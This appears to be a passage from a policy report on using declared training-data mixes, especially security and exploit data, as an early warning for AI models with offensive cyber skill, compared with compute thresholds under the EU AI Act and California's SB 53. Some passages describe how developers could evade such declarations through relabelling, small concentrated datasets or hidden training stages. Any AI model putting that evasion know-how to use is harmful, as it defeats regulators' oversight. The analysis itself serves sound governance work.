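Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 models, that scores scatter by 10 points, and that the share of security text has a spread of half a percentage point. If the share is unrelated to the other predictors, R² is 0 and the standard error is 4.6 points for each percentage point of security text. A true effect of 10 points would be detectable. If compute and date account for 90% of the variation in the share, the standard error rises to 14.5 points and the same effect would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 160 models.

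Errors in the reported shares bias the comparison against data. Deep Ignorance showed that two filters can produce shares that differ ninefold from the same documents. Random errors of this kind shrink the estimated effect of a share towards zero, especially when the share is correlated with the other predictors. If compute and date explain 90% of the variance in the true share, errors with a tenth of the true share's variance halve the estimated effect. The regression then attributes part of the data's effect to compute and date. Compute could therefore appear to predict capability better than data does merely because developers measure compute more accurately.

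Leaked test items bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A model trained on more public code and security writing has probably seen more of the test material, so its score rises through memory as well as skill. The same constant includes both effects. Using test items written after every model in the comparison had finished training would remove most of the memory effect.

Comparing pairs of models from the same base avoids some of these problems. For GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, subtracting one score from the other cancels the pretraining terms and leaves only the changes in post-training. Testers can also run open-weight models on their own computers with the same tools and token budget, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A few dozen same-base pairs could show whether models with more security practice gain more on hacking tests than on general ones. For this to work, developers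 would have to disclose how many practice tasks they added, and they must not always have expanded coding practice at the same time.

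## Declared data mixes as a warning before training

Outsiders cannot run that regression because developers keep their data mixes private. But a developer knows much of its own mix before training starts, and a regulator could ask for it then and use it as a risk indicator, an early measurement that signals the need for closer testing. The indicator would be useful if it picked out the models that need early cyber tests better than a compute figure alone does, even if it did not explain where hacking skill comes from.

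### What the current thresholds count

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, still includes that figure after amendments earlier in the year.

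The Commission can also designate a model that stays below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists "the quality or size of the data set" alongside parameters and compute. The annex suggests tokens as a measure but does not mention the subject of the data. An official could perhaps argue that a large amount of exploit data is a matter of quality, but the wording gives developers no reason to count how much of it they use.

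The Commission could add the data mix to the criteria without a new law, because Article 52 (also in Mishcon de Reya's copy) lets it update the annex. This probably won't happen soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list.

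California's SB 53, in force since 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Such risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

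Neither threshold fits the leading open-weight models well. The estimate for GLM-5, 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the EU's figure. If the base of GLM-5.3 took about as much compute, later training would have had to add

(10²⁵ − 6.8 × 10²⁴) / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 13 trillion tokens

to bring the model over the line. The open-weight model that CAISI ranked first for cyber capability in September may therefore escape the EU's presumption. Kimi K3, at a rough 1.8 × 10²⁵, is probably above it. But K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, so K3.1 Pro is probably outside SB 53 even though it matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges.

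### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer that uses less compute to evade the threshold generally gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models regulators should hear about and examine, and would then use evaluations of the model itself to determine the safeguards.

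Heim and Koessler also rated compute against other measures. They call the ratings preliminary.

| | Training compute | Amount and quality of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Medium to high |
| Measurable before development | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium to high |

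Data is rated equal to compute on correlation with risk and lower on every practical criterion except timing. These ratings cover risk in general, though, and the amount and quality of data rather than its subject. A count of hacking tasks might correlate with hacking skill more closely than either rating implies, but it would also be easier to disguise.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is imperfect but reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they propose for it. Regulators can also update an outdated threshold.

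Hooker has turned out to be largely right about how quickly compute thresholds become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to examine, but it would leave models like GLM-5.3 even further below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar position to Heim and Koessler. It accepts much of the criticism and recommends ways to close the loopholes, but keeps the threshold because it makes potentially dangerous models so easy to identify in advance.

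The evidence from 2026 fits less well with what Heim and Koessler wrote about post-training. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. They cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but doubted that it would let a model skip several generations. GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone, and by the earlier extrapolation its gain on ExploitBench was equivalent to using about 40 times the compute. That extrapolation is crude, and the gain was much smaller on general tests. But counting the extra FLOP of post-training, as California does, would still miss most of its effect on hacking ability.

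### The case for governing data

Most work on regulating training data concerns privacy, copyright and bias. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, instead ask how control over data could give governments new ways to oversee the most advanced models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and rejects as outdated the idea that the models with the most compute drive the risk.

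That claim is too strong for hacking. In the removal experiments, the effect of data grew with model size, so the same exploit data should matter more in a large model than in a small one, and a rule that ignored compute would not account for this difference.

Data is also much harder to control than compute. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that governance should start with data, because even fairly small models can match larger ones when trained on sufficiently specific material. But it concedes that anyone can copy data, and increasingly generate it, while the compute for a frontier training run is easy to detect and count. Regulators can tell from compute that a model was trained, but not what it was trained on, so the paper recommends using both.

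Generated data makes the problem worse. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that it could undermine the governance of compute as well as data. Cyber-Zero's developers, for example, produced thousands of hacking trajectories without any real practice machines, so a rule restricting access to such machines would not have affected them.

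The two approaches can also be combined. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a separate compute threshold for models specialised in biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense, partly because specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do and depend much more on data quality. Still, the order is a precedent for setting compute thresholds according to the subject of the training data.

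### What developers disclose today

Since August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

| Part of the form | What the developer enters | What it would reveal about hacking data |
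|---|---|---|
| Overall size | For text, one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | No shares. "Source code" is one example of a type of content |
| Public datasets | Names of large datasets and a general description of the others | The name of a security dataset, if it is very large |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | Nothing |
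| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Perhaps a brief mention |
| Web crawling | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Large security sites, without token counts |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | The product, but not what its users did with it |
| Generated data | The models that produced it | Possible distillation, but not the subject |
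| Other sources | A description in words | Perhaps reinforcement learning tasks, without a count |
| Data processing | How the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | No removal of lawful security text |

The form would not reveal the share of exploit data or the number of hacking environments. The Commission says in the notice that developers need not give "the exact mix and composition of data sources". Even a dataset made up entirely of exploits could go unnamed, because a public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, that is 300 billion tokens, more than three times the possible security text that the RedSage team's classifier found in all of FineWeb.

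A developer could also take exploit code from a public code-hosting site, and the domain list would then show only that site's name. If a security company licensed its private collection of exploits to the developer, the developer would have to state on the form only what type of media the collection contained.

The form has these gaps because it is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. Some entries would still be useful. In the field for generated data, developers are supposed to name any model whose outputs they trained on, so an honest answer from Moonshot would settle whether K3 was trained on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. But the summary is due only when the model reaches the market, which is too late for an early warning.

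California's SB 53 requires even less. Developers must report a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also report its risk assessments. These reports don't have to cover training data.

Voluntary disclosure varies widely. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the amount of training text, its collection and its labelling as "Undisclosed", although anyone can download the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its Olmo 3 models stage by stage. An outsider can count the security text in Olmo 3's data but would first have to define it. Estimates of the share of such text in FineWeb, made with the classifiers from RedSage and Primus, range from 0.008% to 0.6%, so without a common definition even open data would give a regulator figures that differ by a factor of 75.

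### Three known cases

The frontier models whose training choices are known provide a rough test of this warning. The table assumes that each developer had honestly declared before training what it later said in public, and that the declaration covered post-training.

| Model | Declaration | Warning from data? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | More security data and practice tasks than GLM-5.2 | Yes | Possibly not | Exploitation scores rose sharply |
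| Mythos Preview | No training aimed at hacking | No | Almost certainly | First model to complete The Last Ones |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data removed from the later stages | No | Probably | Most of the gain over K3 remained |

GLM-5.3 is the indicator's one success, and only if the declaration covers post-training, because a declaration limited to pretraining would have been identical for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Even then, the warning would have been about flaw discovery instead of exploitation. That matters little if the warning leads to a full set of cyber tests, but a regulator who tested only flaw discovery could have used CyberGym and seen a modest improvement.

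A declared data mix would clearly have failed to flag Mythos Preview. A declaration that also counted general coding practice might have flagged it, but every leading developer is expanding such practice, so the warning would apply to nearly every new frontier model. Training compute is a better warning in this case. The EU's compute threshold corresponds roughly to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Mythos Preview is almost certainly well above it.

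A true statement about training data can mislead, as the case of K3.1 Pro shows. Moonshot removed security data, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports the company's view that this reduced the model's offensive performance. A regulator who knew only about the removal might have tested the model last. Yet K3.1 Pro was far more capable than K3, the last version that government institutes had tested. A declared removal should therefore not cancel a warning until tests measure how much offensive skill remains.

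The indicator can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's practice puzzles for gpt-oss-120b would have triggered a warning, but the model's score barely moved.

Testing every model flagged by either compute or data would probably have caught all three models in the table, while using only one of these measures might have missed at least one. But these models became known because they were good at hacking. A fair trial of the combined rule would also need models that turned out to be weak, to show how often the rule leads to unnecessary testing.

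### What a useful declaration would contain

A single percentage would hide most of what matters. The experiments described earlier suggest asking for at least these items.

| Item | What the developer states | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security texts and exploit data | Different tokens and number of repeats, for each stage | A late stage can be a tiny share of the total and still change the model |
| General code | The same, with security fixes counted separately | Fixes teach both repair and attack |
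| Agent trajectories | Number of distinct tasks and of recorded attempts | 486 recorded attempts round to 0.00% of tokens |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Number of tasks by skill, and attempts per task | The model writes its own text, so a data share has little meaning |
| Generated data | Which model wrote it, and that model's scores on hacking tests | Working habits can pass from one model to another |
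| Removals | Stages covered, filter used and estimated remainder | Removal from late stages leaves earlier learning in place |

Suppose a developer plans a model with 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data, including 32 billion tokens of security text and exploits. It then adds a mid-training step of 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them on security, and increases its hacking environments from 200 to 3,000. The overall share of security data rises from 0.11% to 0.12%. A regulator who saw only that percentage would notice almost no change, while the full declaration would show that a tenth of the mid-training data concerned security and that the number of hacking environments had grown fifteenfold.

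Nobody knows yet which absolute numbers are dangerous, so the declaration should describe changes from an earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, proposes a similar approach to cyber risk in a report, with compute as an initial signal, followed by tests that compare the new model with a reference model. A regulator could use the same reference model to compare training data. For example, if a developer had doubled the number of exploitation tasks since its last independently tested model, testers would get access to an unfinished version of the new model during training. This threshold is a guess, and regulators would have to adjust it once they could compare declarations with test scores. After a year or two, those comparisons would also supply much of the evidence that the regression in the previous section lacked.

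A single filing before pretraining would come too early, because developers often choose their reinforcement learning tasks months later. They should file before each training stage and again if their plans change substantially. The European Commission's form already requires updates after further training, every six months or sooner if the new data is materially significant. Moonshot took only about three months to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so a six-month update could easily arrive after the model it was meant to warn about.

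### Relabelling

Using less compute to avoid scrutiny weakens a developer's model, but renaming a task in its data declaration does not. For example, a developer could honestly label an exercise in which a model crashes a video player with a malformed file as either vulnerability research or software testing. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so a similar rule for data declarations would not prevent developers from choosing convenient labels.

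Classifying each environment by what earns the reward would help. If the model scores points for crashing a program, running its own code on another machine or gaining higher privileges, the task counts as offensive practice, whatever the developer calls it. Text has no reward to inspect, so regulators would have to supply a common classifier and accept its errors. Consistent errors matter less when declarations are used to measure changes in the data mix.

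Agreeing on a set of labels will take some time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, states that the Commission had not yet requested any technical standards for general-purpose models.

### Trade secrets and dangerous detail

Developers have good commercial reasons to hide their data mixes. The CAMEL study showed that a well-chosen mix can improve a model without making it larger, and a competitor could copy that mix for free. The European Commission left the exact mix out of its public form partly to protect this kind of knowledge.

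Publication could also be dangerous, because a table of which security data went into each training stage, next to the resulting hacking scores, would help anyone trying to build an offensive model. The detailed declaration should therefore go to the regulator in confidence, and the public could get broad ranges. California already has a similar arrangement for the risks from developers' internal use of models. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

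Confidential filing would prevent outside researchers from checking the regulator's conclusions or using the data to improve forecasts. The regulator could still publish some results, such as how often a warning preceded a large rise in scores, without releasing the underlying mixes.

### Checking a declaration

Suppose a developer declares that 0.1% of its pretraining documents concern security, while the true figure is 1%. An inspector who draws 1,000 documents at random would expect to find one security document under the declared share and ten under the true one. If the inspector investigates whenever the sample contains four or more, an honest developer would be investigated about 2% of the time, and the dishonest one would escape about 1% of the time. Checking a large share therefore takes only a small sample, provided that the inspector can draw it from the real training set. The developer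 could file a digital fingerprint of the data before training so that it could not swap the files afterwards.

Random sampling misses small, concentrated datasets. If someone mixed CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories into ten billion documents, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including one. A developer could also train on files it never showed the inspector. Compute records would expose a large hidden training stage, but for a model the size of GLM-5, 50 billion extra tokens would take only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is under 0.2% of the model's total training compute and would be hard to tell apart from a few failed experiments. For post-training, inspectors would have to examine the list of environments, the code that assigns rewards and the training logs.

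Checking declared data mixes takes skilled staff. The Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and they cover far more than cybersecurity. They could probably sample the training text of a few developers each year, but not follow every reinforcement learning run.

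By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Under the law, it should favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A data declaration would only partly meet the first condition and would do badly on the other two. Compute remains the better basis for deciding which developers must file, and the data declaration would then help decide which of their models to test first.

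### The cost to defenders

Defenders need models that understand attacks. Carlini and colleagues noted that the same improvements also help a model fix flaws. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If a large amount of security data led to delays or bad publicity, developers might remove it and leave defenders with worse tools.

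They might also replace hacking tasks with more general coding practice. A model trained that way could, like Mythos Preview, have plenty of offensive skill without any warning in its declaration, in which case the rule would have made models look safer without reducing the risk.

Lowering the compute threshold for models with security data, as the US order did for biology, seems a natural way to include GLM-5.3, but it would also affect small teams. Qwen3-32B, the largest model that the CTF-Dojo team fine-tuned, had a similar amount of pretraining compute to GLM-5.3. It used about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-8B. A rule that covered every model with that much compute and any hacking practice would treat a research model that solved a third of its test puzzles like the leading open-weight model. A minimum number of environments would separate the two,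 but it would also exempt models trained on small sets that work well.

A warning that leads only to a test does much less harm than one that leads to restrictions. China's draft export controls, which ChinaTechNews.com also describes, would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, which defenders use every day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so twelve runs cost about $2,000 in model use, plus the testers' time. A regulator can afford many false alarms at that price. But a rule that delayed releases or banned security data based on a declaration alone would need a far more accurate indicator.
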